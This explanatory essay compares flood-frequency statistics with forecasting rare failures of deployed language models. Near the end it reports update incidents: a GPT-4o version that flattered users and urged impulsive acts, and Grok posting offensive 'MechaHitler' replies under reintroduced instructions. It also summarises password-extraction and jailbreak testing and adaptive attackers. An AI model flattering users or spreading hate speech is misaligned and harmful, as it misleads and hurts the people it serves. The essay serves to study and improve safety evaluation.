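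When the developer can name a rare kind of input, adding it to the test deliberately takes far fewer inputs than sampling at random. The developer can write 1,000 prompts of that kind, fit their tail separately, and weight the result by the kind's share of real traffic. Finding 1,000 examples of a 1-in-10-million kind at random would take 10 billion inputs. Hydrologists can't do the same for floods caused by hurricanes, because they can't produce more hurricanes to measure.

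Without the weighting, a forecast would overstate a kind's frequency 10,000-fold if that kind made up 10% of the test but only 1 in 100,000 real inputs. The developer also has to estimate each kind's share of real inputs, which may change after release. An error in that estimate has a limited effect, since a share three times too high makes the forecast frequency for that kind three times too high. Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous, even during an evaluation.

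But a varied test includes only the kinds of input somebody thought of, and the need for others can be hard to see in advance. Christensen and Hayes, in *Flow Frequency Mixed-Population Analysis*, describe Nebraska's Elkhorn River, where both snowmelt and rain cause floods. Engineers saw no clear need to analyze the two separately until March 2019, when a violent storm dropped rain on a record snowpack over deeply frozen ground. After that flood, no single curve realistically fitted the record at one gauge, but separate curves for snowmelt and rain did.

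From the start, engineers at Glendive, Montana, separated floods caused by ice jams from other floods, yet the flow estimates barely changed. Ice jams occur when flow is fairly low, but they raise the water level by blocking the river. Christensen and Hayes report that the engineers therefore analyzed water levels as well. A language-model developer can likewise test a known kind of input with a risk score that doesn't measure the harm that input causes. For instance, a score based on the first word of a reply misses a password that the model reveals in the second sentence.

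Neither remedy covers a kind of input that is too rare to turn up at random and that nobody has thought of. A test before release also can't include a kind that doesn't exist yet, such as a jailbreak technique that someone invents a month later.

A developer can at least estimate how much of today's traffic belongs to kinds the test missed. This share is roughly the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the test divided by the number of test inputs, a result that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If 50 kinds appear only once among 10,000 test inputs, about 0.5% of new inputs will belong to kinds the test didn't contain. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is about 12.5 million messages whose risk the developer hasn't measured.

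## What did hydrologists learn when rivers stopped behaving as before?

A test can include every kind of input in today's traffic and still give a poor forecast, because conditions may change after the test ends. All the forecasts described so far assume stationarity, meaning that the underlying probabilities stay the same over time. This assumption is often false for rivers, and hydrologists have argued for decades about how to respond.

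As the climate gradually warms, air can hold about 7% more water vapor per degree Celsius, so the heaviest rain should become heavier. Rain gauges in many regions have recorded this increase. But floods have not clearly grown to match. Sharma, Wasko and Lettenmaier (2018) cite many studies that found little or no increase in flood size, including some that found more decreases than increases. One possible reason is that warm weather also dries the soil, which then absorbs more of the rain. Hydrologists therefore can't assume that a river's floods will follow the trend in rainfall.

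Dams, channel works and growing cities change a river faster than a changing climate does, and usually at a known time. For a language model, an update to the model itself is most like these changes, while a shift in what users ask for is more like a change in climate. Little Sugar Creek, which drains the center of Charlotte, North Carolina, shows how much a growing city can change flood risk. In *Flood frequency analysis for nonstationary annual peak records*, Villarini, Smith and colleagues (2009) fitted 83 years of the creek's yearly peaks with a distribution whose mean and variance could drift over time. Under a single fixed distribution, the 100-year flood is about 350 m³/s. A flood of that size had a return period of more than 5,000 years in 1957 and about 8 years in 2007 under the drifting distribution. The 5,000-year figure is a long extrapolation from 83 peaks, but even a much smaller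 change would make the fixed estimate useless for planning.

Rivers also have wet and dry spells that can last for decades, even when neither the land nor the long-term climate changes. Harold Hurst, a British hydrologist who studied the Nile to plan its reservoirs, reported in 1951 that wet years cluster far more than they would if each year were independent. A record that covers only part of such a swing can seem to show a trend or a sudden shift.

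Clustering also makes a record less informative than its length suggests. If yearly flows have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of an n-year average is

σ/n^(1 − H)

where H, the Hurst coefficient, is 0.5 for independent years and higher for clustered ones. With H = 0.7, a typical value for rivers, 20 years of measurements determine the average only about as well as six independent years would. A hundred years are worth about 16.

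### The Colorado River Compact

In 1922, negotiators for seven US states used such a record to divide the Colorado River's water. The Colorado River Compact gave 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the states upstream and the same amount to those downstream. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic meters, enough to cover an acre one foot deep.) A 1944 treaty allotted Mexico another 1.5 million, bringing the total to 16.5 million.

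The negotiators estimated the river's average flow at about 16.4 million acre-feet from about two decades of measurements. Those decades turned out to be unusually wet. Over the twentieth century, the average was closer to 15 million. Since 2000 it has been about 12.4 million, a quarter less than the amount promised. Tree rings, which tend to be wider in wet years, suggest that the early 1900s were among the wettest periods on the river in about 500 years.

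Part of the Colorado's recent decline comes from warming, which dries the river basin, so the river's flow shows both a long natural swing and a trend. But the negotiators' estimate would have been too high even in a constant climate. The error did more harm because the compact granted fixed volumes of water instead of percentages of the flow, so any overestimate led to a shortage. And the negotiators needed only the average flow, which is much easier to estimate than a 100-year flood.

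### Is stationarity dead?

In 2008, P. C. D. Milly and six other scientists declared in the journal *Science* that "stationarity is dead". They argued that human-caused climate change was altering rainfall, snowmelt and river flow everywhere, so water planners should stop assuming stationarity by default. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, counted 1,350 papers that contained the phrase "stationarity is dead" by March 2014.

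Koutsoyiannis and Montanari object that many of these papers confuse nonstationarity with change. A stationary process changes all the time, but its probability distribution stays the same. They call a model nonstationary if some property of the distribution, such as the mean, is a deterministic function of time, one that can be calculated in advance. They say that an analyst who uses such a model must derive the function from a known cause and then check it against data not used to build the model.

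They illustrate the danger with a series of 1,000 values simulated from a stationary process with long swings. The first 150 values, which represent the past, jump upward at time 70 and drop at time 120. An analyst following common practice would fit a separate average to each of the three periods. Those averages are useless for predicting the remaining 850 values, because the same process produced the whole series.

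An unjustified trend also makes a forecast look too precise. A fitted trend accounts for some of the past variation, so the analyst attributes less of it to chance. If the trend is part of a long swing, the analyst will underestimate how much future floods can vary. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari recommend a stationary model that allows for long swings. The analyst would then use the recent average and a smaller variance to forecast the near future, and the long-run average and the full variance to forecast the distant future.

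They make exceptions for known causes. If a city has grown or engineers have built a dam, the analyst should adjust the older measurements to show what the flow would have been under present conditions, then fit a stationary model to the adjusted record. If engineers plan to change the river, a model that varies with time is justified, because the plans make the change predictable.

In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) reached a similar conclusion from three published examples, including Little Sugar Creek. An analyst who fits a trend has to estimate more parameters, choose the trend's form (such as a straight line or a curve), and assume that this form will hold throughout the life of the structure. They found that the added uncertainty can cancel any gain in accuracy, and that a wrong choice can easily give physically inconsistent results. They advise keeping a stationary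 model unless the analyst can identify a well-defined mechanism behind the change.

In one of its applications, *Return Levels under Nonstationarity* reports a stationary estimate of the 100-year flood that is 29% to 32% lower than the estimates that allow for change. The difference was not statistically significant, because allowing for change at least doubled the range of uncertainty. This doesn't show that the lower estimate is safe to build for, since with ranges so wide, even a large and real difference could fail a significance test.

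In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) accept that time-varying models have more parameters and therefore more uncertainty, but ask whether planners should ignore the effects of climate change just because those effects are hard to quantify. They also point out that some of their critics recommend assuming greater uncertainty about the future than about the past, which is itself a nonstationary assumption because the distribution widens with time.

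The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Milly and colleagues want estimates that draw on climate theory, climate models and expert judgment, not just trends in flood records. They disagree with Koutsoyiannis and Montanari about whether warming counts as a predictable cause. There is good physical reason to expect warming to change floods, but climate models differ on the size of the change on any particular river, and sometimes on its direction. Milly and colleagues think planners should use these projections along with their uncertainties, while Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would wait for credible predictions. Milly and colleagues admit that nobody has yet found a suitable replacement for stationarity.

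### Why real trends are hard to detect

The flood record can't quickly show whether extreme floods have changed, because they vary so much by chance. At a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *What Should Be the Interface Between the Science of Hydrologic Extremes*, Tim Cohn of the US Geological Survey said that hydrologists would notice a 20% change in a river's average yearly flow almost immediately, but that a similar change in its 100-year flood is hard to detect. He reported essentially no trends at about 1,500 US gauges in areas little affected by development.

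A trend in flood sizes can easily go unnoticed. The Gumbel-tailed river from the earlier comparison of tail shapes has location 100, scale 30 and a 100-year flood of 238. If its floods of every size grew steadily by a total of 20% over 50 years, a standard trend test on the 50 yearly peaks would detect the growth only about one time in five. By the end of that period, a flood of 238 would have a return period of 27 years.

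Cohn also complained that, in practice, engineers seldom account for construction in a river's drainage area, even though nobody disputes that it increases floods. As a result, they often greatly underestimate the risk. One workshop participant considered changes in land use at least as important for rivers as climate change.

### Predicting the second half of the record

Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, tested which approach predicts best. They took 1,250 records of yearly flood peaks from US rivers, fitted models to the first half of each record, and compared the predictions with the second half. All the models used the log-Pearson type III distribution, the standard curve for floods in the United States. They made three predictions for each river:

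- The stationary model kept the same parameters throughout.
- The trend model let the parameters change over time and extended that change through the second half.
- The updated stationary model took the trend model's parameters at the end of the first half and held them constant from then on.

The stationary model gave the best predictions overall. Extending the trend rarely improved on them, even on rivers where the trend continued. Luke and colleagues found strong evidence for the updated stationary model over both alternatives on rivers where physical changes to the drainage area, such as those from human activity, had affected floods during the first half of the record.

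A simplified case shows why extending a real trend doesn't help. Suppose the record is 80 years long, the average flood rises steadily, and the analyst fits a straight line to the first 40 years to predict the average flood over the last 40. Let σ be the standard deviation of the yearly floods. The "rise" in the table is the difference between the averages of the two halves.

| Prediction | Standard error | Part of the rise it misses | Smallest expected error when the rise is |
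|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.16σ | All | Under 0.3σ |
| Updated stationary | 0.32σ | Half | 0.3σ to 0.95σ |
| Trend extended | 0.57σ | None | Over 0.95σ |

Extending the trend line removes the bias but more than triples the standard error, because a small error in the slope grows with every year of extrapolation. For the river with location 100 and scale 30, the trend prediction is best only if the average flood rises by more than about 31% from the first half of the record to the second. If the rise is smaller, the analyst will do better without extending it, even though it can be real and continue for decades.

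Human changes also tend to level off. A growing city can make floods larger for 30 years, but the increase slows once developers have built on most of the land. Extending the trend would then overestimate later floods, which may be one reason the updated stationary model did so well on altered rivers.

The test has two limits. Half a record often contains no 100-year flood, so the comparison depends mostly on ordinary floods. The records also all ended by 2017, so an approach that worked on them could do worse if warming changes floods faster in the coming decades than it did in the last century.

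### Fitting only the years after a shift

An analyst who suspects an abrupt change can discard the data from before it. Berton and Rahmani tried this in *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions* (2025), using 84 US gauges with more than 100 years of records each. Human activity had barely disturbed 18 of the rivers and had altered the other 66. They looked for a significant shift with the Pettitt test, which compares the ranks of the values before and after each possible date. When they found one, they fitted a separate curve to each part of the record.

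At most of the undisturbed sites, flood estimates were highest when based on the years after the shift. Berton and Rahmani attribute this to recent changes in climate. At several of the altered sites, the earlier years gave higher estimates. A dam built partway through the record could cause this by holding back later floods.

Using only one part of the record made the estimates more reliable for moderate floods, up to a return period of about 25 years. The limit makes sense because splitting a record leaves less data in each part. If a shift comes halfway through a 100-year record, the 50 years after it will contain two 25-year floods on average, but have only a 39% chance of containing a 100-year flood. Halving the record also increases the standard error by about 40%. An analyst who estimates the 1,000-year flood from only the years after the shift is therefore using data from the right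 conditions, but much less of it.

The method also depends on the shift being real. The Pettitt test assumes that the years are independent, so a long wet spell can look like a permanent change. The simulated series with jumps at times 70 and 120 could easily mislead such a test. Slater and colleagues, in *Nonstationary weather and water extremes*, caution that a shift seen over 30 years may prove temporary in a longer record. The date of a dam or a channel project is much better evidence, because the analyst knows it without looking at the flood data.

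### What is a return period when the odds change?

When the yearly chance p of a flood is constant, 1/p is both the return period and the average wait for a flood. If p changes from year to year, the two differ.

The expected waiting time is the average number of years until the first flood that reaches a given level. Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, give the formula. If p₀ is the chance in the first year, p₁ in the second and so on, the expected wait in years is

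T = 1 + (1 − p₀) + (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

Each term is the probability that the flood has not come by the start of that year. If p is constant, the sum is 1/p.

Engineers can also calculate the chance of at least one such flood during a structure's design life, the number of years it has to last. For a design life of L years, this chance is 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)…(1 − p_(L−1)), which is the aggregate-risk formula with years in place of inputs. For a language model, each p could be the probability of at least one serious failure on a given day.

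Suppose a levee can withstand any flood smaller than today's 100-year flood, so p is 1% in the first year. The table compares what happens if p stays constant, grows by 2% of its value each year, or shrinks at the same rate.

| | p constant | p growing | p shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance after 50 years | 1% | 2.7% | 0.36% |
| Chance of a flood within 10 years | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Chance of a flood within 50 years | 39% | 57% | 27% |
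| Chance of a flood within 100 years | 63% | 96% | 35% |
| Expected waiting time | 100 years | 47 years | Infinite |

Over ten years, the change hardly matters. One participant in the National Academies workshop thought it probably unimportant for any structure with a life of less than 50 years, but this depends on how fast conditions are changing. In the table, growing odds raise the 50-year risk from 39% to 57%. For a river with location 100 and scale 30, a 14% increase in flood size over the 50 years would be enough to raise p this much. To bring the 50-year risk back to 39%, engineers would have to build for what is now roughly the 170-year flood, assuming its yearly chance grows at the same rate.

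If the odds of a flood too big for the levee keep shrinking by 2% a year, there is a 61% chance that one never comes, so the average wait is infinite. That figure is correct but unhelpful, because the levee still has a 27% chance of facing such a flood within 50 years.

The expected waiting time also depends on conditions in the distant future. Calvani and Perona give the example of a flood with a return period of 200 years and a slow upward trend in its frequency. The first 500 terms of the formula, one for each year, add up to only 73% of the expected wait, and the first 1,000 add up to 97%. The analyst therefore has to assume that the trend will continue for about a millennium. The risk over a 50-year design life depends only on the next 50 years, which makes it the better measure for most decisions.

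### When the ordinary formula is good enough

Calvani and Perona asked how slowly conditions must change for 1/p, calculated from current conditions, to remain a good estimate of the expected waiting time. They limited how fast the return period could change, in years per year, and called this limit a. With a = 0.05, the smallest value they report, 1/p was wrong by about 5%.

A short calculation explains this result. If the return period starts at T and falls steadily by a years each year, the expected waiting time is approximately

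T/(1 + a)

For a 100-year flood, the ordinary formula gives an expected wait of 100 years. The true value is about 95 years when a = 0.05 and 50 years when a = 1.

The limit of 0.05 is so strict that, after 50 years, a 100-year flood could have become at most as frequent as a 97.5-year flood. In the levee example, the return period initially falls by about two years per year, 40 times faster than the limit allows. At Little Sugar Creek, the return period fell by an average of about 100 years per year between 1957 and 2007.

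Rarer events require steadier conditions. With a = 0.05, the yearly chance of a 100-year flood can grow by at most about 0.05% of its value each year, but for a 10,000-year flood the limit is 0.0005%. No river record is precise enough to confirm such slow growth. Calvani and Perona treat the trend as known, so their 5% covers only the error from using the simpler formula. The uncertainty in p from a short record is usually much larger.

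### Official practice

The Environment Agency's *Rapid Evidence Assessment of Non-Stationarity in Sources of UK Flooding* reports that British estimates of extremes generally assume stationarity, except for mean sea level. The agency, which manages flood risk in England, has since developed interim guidance for rivers whose floods are changing. *Development of interim national guidance on non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation* (Faulkner, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) provides the scientific basis for that guidance. Developers in England plan for future floods by adding a percentage to the estimated peak flow. The Environment Agency sets these percentages by region and period using climate projections, so developers don't have to extend a trend from a river's own record.

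The U.S. Geological Survey's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States*, published in 2025, also estimates current conditions instead of extending past trends. It adjusts the flood that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year to the conditions of 2020. Of 153 candidate gauges, 137 met the requirements for an adjustment based on time. At 98 gauges, the hydrologists could instead base the adjustment on yearly precipitation, temperature or snowfall. The two methods gave similar estimates where both applied. This mildly supports the time-based method, though the support would be stronger if rainfall and temperature had not also been changing over time.

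The United States is also changing its national rainfall standard, which engineers use to design storm drains and other infrastructure. The current standard, Atlas 14, assumes that the odds of extreme rainfall don't change over time. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, is replacing it with Atlas 15, the first edition to allow for trends. NOAA planned to publish one volume of present-day estimates and another of projections to 2100, starting with the lower 48 states in 2026 and adding the rest of the country in 2027.

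The projections may not be published. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that work on them had been on hold for months after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review. In a NOAA presentation, Smith (2025) said that the full release would contain only the present-day estimates. The standard would then account for changes in rainfall up to now but not for those during the life of a new storm drain, so engineers would have to add their own allowance for future rainfall.

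## How does a shifting query mix move the tail?

A model's failure rate can rise while the model itself stays the same, because users start asking for different things. The query mix is the set of shares that different kinds of request have in a model's traffic. Call each kind a segment. If segment i has a share wᵢ and the model fails on a fraction rᵢ of its requests, the overall failure rate is

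r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Suppose 0.1% of traffic belongs to a risky segment in which the model fails once in 1,000 replies, and on everything else it fails once in 10 million. Then

r = 0.001 × 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0000001 ≈ 1.1 per million

If the risky segment grows to 1% of traffic, r rises about ninefold to 10.1 per million, even though the other 99% of traffic is as safe as before. At 2.5 billion replies a day, failures rise from about 2,750 a day to about 25,000.

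Much larger shifts can be harmless. Tax questions to Anthropic's model Claude were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, according to the June edition of the company's Economic Index reports on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). If Claude is equally likely to give dangerous help with tax returns and with other requests, that surge leaves the rate of dangerous help unchanged. The effect of a shift depends on the change in a segment's share multiplied by the difference between the segment's failure rate and that of the traffic it replaces.

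### Why ordinary drift measures miss the change

A developer can monitor drift by measuring how far the distribution of recent inputs has moved from that of the test inputs. One common measure is the KL divergence. It takes the logarithm of how much more likely each input is under the recent distribution than under the test distribution, and averages this over the recent inputs. Another is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Both are averages over all traffic, so a change in a tiny part of the traffic has little effect on them.

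In the example, the risky segment's growth from 0.1% to 1% raises failures ninefold and gives a KL divergence of 0.014. Anthropic found that personal use makes up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Treating work and personal use as two segments gives a divergence of about 0.04, roughly three times as large. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the rise in failures would therefore also go off every weekend because of this routine change in use.

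Schwarzer and Niekum prove that no fixed threshold on KL divergence and Wasserstein distance can rule out a large gap between the tails of the test and deployment distributions. For any small divergence κ and any large gap D, once n is big enough, there are test and deployment distributions of the risk score whose KL divergence and Wasserstein distance are both at most κ, but whose one-in-n scores differ by at least D.

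Their proof constructs such a pair. Let the test scores be exponential with a mean of 1, so that one input in n scores above log n. For the deployment distribution, replace a fraction 2/n of the inputs with ones that score at least log n + D. At least two deployment inputs in n now score that high, so the one-in-n score has risen by at least D. The two measures barely move:

KL divergence ≤ (3/n)·log(1 + 2e^D)

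Wasserstein distance ≤ 2(log n + D)/n

When n is one million and D is 10, both are below 0.00005. Yet an input as risky as the new one-in-a-million input would be about 22,000 times rarer than one in a million under the test distribution. The distributions differ in only two inputs per million, which hardly affect an average but determine the one-in-a-million score.

The proof fixes κ first and n afterwards. For a fixed n, a small enough divergence limits the gap, but the precision required is impractical. Guaranteeing a gap of less than 1 at the one-in-a-billion input requires a KL divergence below about 4 in 10 billion, which a developer would need more than a billion conversations to confirm. Schwarzer and Niekum also note that the result doesn't rule out a forecast with a very large safety margin.

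Comparing risk scores works better than comparing topics. The developer can score a sample of real traffic and compare its top 1-in-1,000 score with the test's. This reveals a shift in the tail as far out as both samples reach. Beyond that, the developer again has to assume a shape for the tail.

### A forecast from the mildest prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested a severe shift in their password game, in which the prompts are meant to make a small model reveal a password. They fitted the line to 44 prompts from the mildest of five families, each with at most a 0.7% chance of extracting the password, then forecast the worst of 891 prompts from the other four. Four of the 891 were adversarial prompts, a type that could extract 25 of the 40 passwords more than half the time.

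The mean squared error, in squared orders of magnitude, was 3.08 when the test and deployment prompts came from the same mix and 13.83 when the mix shifted. A typical error therefore grew from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. The deployment sets contained adversarial prompts in both versions, so most of the additional error must come from fitting the line to milder prompts.

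Real traffic is unlikely to change as completely as it did in this experiment, where no family appeared in both the test and the deployment set. The experiment also shows that a developer can correct for a shift that is known in advance. A simple adjustment learned from other passwords, with the families split in the same way, reduced the squared error from 13.83 to 1.18. This worked because the mild prompts understated the risk by a similar amount each time. The adjustment required scores from the deployment families, which a developer facing an unforeseen shift would not have.

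### How use of ChatGPT and Claude has changed

Some changes in the query mix come from new users. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), and user numbers have grown fastest, in relative terms, in less developed countries. If safety training works less well in languages with little training data, rare harms may be more frequent in those languages, and a mostly English test would not measure those failure rates.

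New users also bring new tasks. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% to 19% of traffic in the three months to February 2026. In its March index, Anthropic (2026) describes this as a typical adoption curve, in which early users favor specific valuable uses such as coding and later users bring a much wider range of tasks. As traffic spreads over more tasks, a test of fixed size will tend to contain fewer examples of each.

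Existing users also change what they use a model for. The economist David Deming, who studied ChatGPT messages with OpenAI's researchers, writes on the blog forklightning that about half of messages were for work in June 2024, but a year later 73% were unrelated to work. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes within groups of users who had signed up at the same time. A developer who adjusted a forecast only for new sign-ups would miss most of that growth.

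A segment's share of traffic can shrink while its number of requests grows. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from nearly 12% of ChatGPT messages to 5% over the year. But work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages eightfold, so total traffic grew nearly sixfold and the number of technical requests more than doubled. The worst request in a segment depends on how many requests the segment receives, so the worst technical request could have become worse even though the share fell.

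The types of query most relevant to severe harm can be a small share of messages. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages in Deming's data, which is nearly 50 million a day if the total is 2.5 billion. Anthropic found that requests for emotional support and medical advice become more common at weekends, so a test built from weekday conversations would underrepresent them.

Other changes happen because a model gains a new ability. After OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, images and other media rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, and to more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). A risk score based on the words of a reply can't measure a harmful picture. Past traffic is also a poor guide to such requests, because few people ask for something a model can't do. OpenAI's deployment simulations replay old conversations,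 so they share this weakness, though the company has tried to separate it from other sources of forecast error.

The shift from chatbots to agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, probably matters most for rare harms. Anthropic reports that producing a blog post or article typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a Claude conversation, but a single human prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. As early as September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of businesses' use of its programming interface as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. An agent that can delete files or send messages may do damage before anyone reads its output.

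People may not read the output afterwards either. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Anthropic is an extreme case, since it builds the agents.

The usage data underrepresent this shift. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. These reports give each use's share but not its failure rate, so nobody can calculate from them how much the overall risk has changed.

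### Attackers who adapt

Attackers change the query mix differently because they learn from the model's replies. Jones and colleagues tested misuse only by attackers who do not adapt.

Suppose each of an attacker's jailbreak attempts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 1%. Now suppose a second attacker starts with the same chance but studies the refusals and improves the prompt, doubling the chance after every ten attempts. The last ten attempts then have about a 5% chance each, and the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 65%. A forecast based on independent draws would treat both attackers as 100 inputs and predict the same risk for each.

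Successful prompts also spread. A jailbreak that works half the time and makes up one in a billion requests adds almost nothing to the 1.1 failures per million in the earlier example. If someone posts it online and its share grows to one in 100,000 requests, it adds five failures per million. Its share grows because the model fails on it. Ordinary changes in use can raise or lower the failure rate, but attackers send more of the requests that the model handles worst. If the developer blocks the prompt, attackers look for another, so the distribution of attacks depends on the defenses.

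Rivers have no counterpart to this, because a storm doesn't search a levee for weak points and return to the one it found. Floods are still not fully independent, since wet years cluster, and their probabilities can drift. People also respond to levees by building houses behind them, which increases the damage from a flood without changing the water level.

A return period for jailbreaks therefore means little without an assumption about how hard attackers will try. Attack traffic may still be fairly predictable overall if most attackers copy well-known prompts, but the worst case depends on the few who invent new prompts.

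### When reweighting repairs the forecast

If only the segments' shares of queries change, the developer only needs to weight each segment's measured failure rate by its new share. To correct the whole tail, the developer weights the segments' survival functions in the same way. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the test had measured both segments correctly.

| Change after the test | True failures per million | Reweighted forecast |
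|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Risky segment grows from 0.1% to 1% of traffic | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Failure rate in the risky segment rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| New segment takes 0.1% of traffic and fails 1 time in 100 | 11.1 | 1.1 |

Even in the favorable case, the developer needs a good estimate of the risky segment's failure rate. A random test of a million inputs would include about 1,000 from that segment, with about one failure among them. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, and reweighting multiplies this uncertainty along with the estimate. Testing 100,000 inputs from the segment would produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

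The segments must also be narrow enough. Suppose the developer tracks only a broad chemistry category that makes up 2% of traffic and contains the whole risky segment. If the risky segment grows from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, chemistry grows from 2% to 2.9%. Reweighting by the broad category then gives a forecast of about 1.6 failures per million, but the true rate is 10.1. The forecast is too low because the risky segment now makes up a larger share of chemistry queries, which raises the category's own failure rate.

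Such changes within a category can be larger than changes in the mix of categories. Anthropic rated how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and found that sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in its chat and office products. About a third of the difference came from a different mix of outputs, and the rest came from users delegating more when they asked for the same kind of output. If the risk of failure rises with autonomy, a developer who tested the chat product and reweighted the results by type of output would miss most of the increase in risk. Rewording a request can also change its risk, even if the topic stays the same.

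A new segment has no old failure rate to reweight. If it makes up 0.5% of traffic and the developer knows nothing else about it, it could add from zero to 5,000 failures per million queries. Schwarzer and Niekum treat such a segment as the extreme case of a kind of input that a test misses by chance.

They also derive a more cautious correction that doesn't require knowing the new shares. Suppose that, above some high score, inputs are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test distribution. The one-in-n score in deployment is then no higher than the one-in-ρn score in the test distribution, so the developer can make the forecast for ρn inputs instead of n. The limit of ρ holds if no segment's share has grown by more than a factor of ρ and the distribution of scores within each segment hasn't changed.

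In the worked forecast from 1,000 test inputs, the riskiest of 100,000 deployment inputs had a forecast p of 0.017. To allow for any segment growing up to tenfold, the developer would use the forecast for a million inputs, which is 0.065. This covers the shift but not sampling error or a bend in the tail. If a new segment scores higher than anything in the old traffic, no value of ρ is large enough.

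## What happens to a forecast when the model is updated?

Reweighting a forecast by segment works only while the model's failure rate within each segment stays the same. An update can change all of those rates at once. It is a regime change, meaning that the underlying process changes abruptly and earlier data no longer represent it, as when a river is dammed. Even without new trained weights, a new system prompt, a new tool or a change to the serving stack (the hardware and software that run the model) can alter the model's replies.

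An update can change the tail without changing the result of a pass-or-fail test. In the worked forecast from 1,000 test inputs, the riskiest of a million inputs had a forecast p of 0.065. Suppose an update makes every p in the test ten times larger. If the developer samples one reply to each test input, the chance that no reply fails is still about 90% or more. But repeating the forecast with the new values raises the forecast p of the riskiest input to 0.22.

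The old risk scores are out of date after an update, but a developer can run the old inputs through the new model before release and measure the scores again.

### Updates that went wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on 25 April and realized by 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

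The update had mostly done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release had liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers. User approval was a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people often like being agreed with. The update combined several changes, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have caused the problem.

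In July 2025, a change of instructions was enough to make Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, post offensive replies in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a software update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), xAI says it noticed the replies the next morning. Engineers then removed instructions one at a time to find the cause. The lines responsible included "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led it to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

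Claude's performance problems in August and September 2025 came from the systems that run the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error, a server misconfiguration that corrupted replies, and a fault in a compiler, which translates programs for a particular chip. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so a test on one can miss a fault on another.

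Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the earliest of these faults to 5 August, about a month before the company opened its investigation, and credits users' detailed reports with helping to find the bugs. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". This was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only the final answer can miss the mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

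Similar problems returned in spring 2026, when three changes to the coding agent Claude Code made it worse although the underlying models had not changed. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of one of them. Engineers wanted to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn. A test could have caught this only by leaving a session idle that long and then continuing it. InfoQ (2026) reports that neither Anthropic's internal evaluations nor its employees' own use caught any of the three.

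All these faults were common enough for users or staff to notice in live use. A change that affected one reply in ten million could last much longer before anyone connected it with an update.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation is the most thorough published attempt to forecast the effect of an update. Williams and colleagues tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The method has five steps:

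1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Use an automated grader to count each known kind of misbehavior. The rate in the sample is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the rates.

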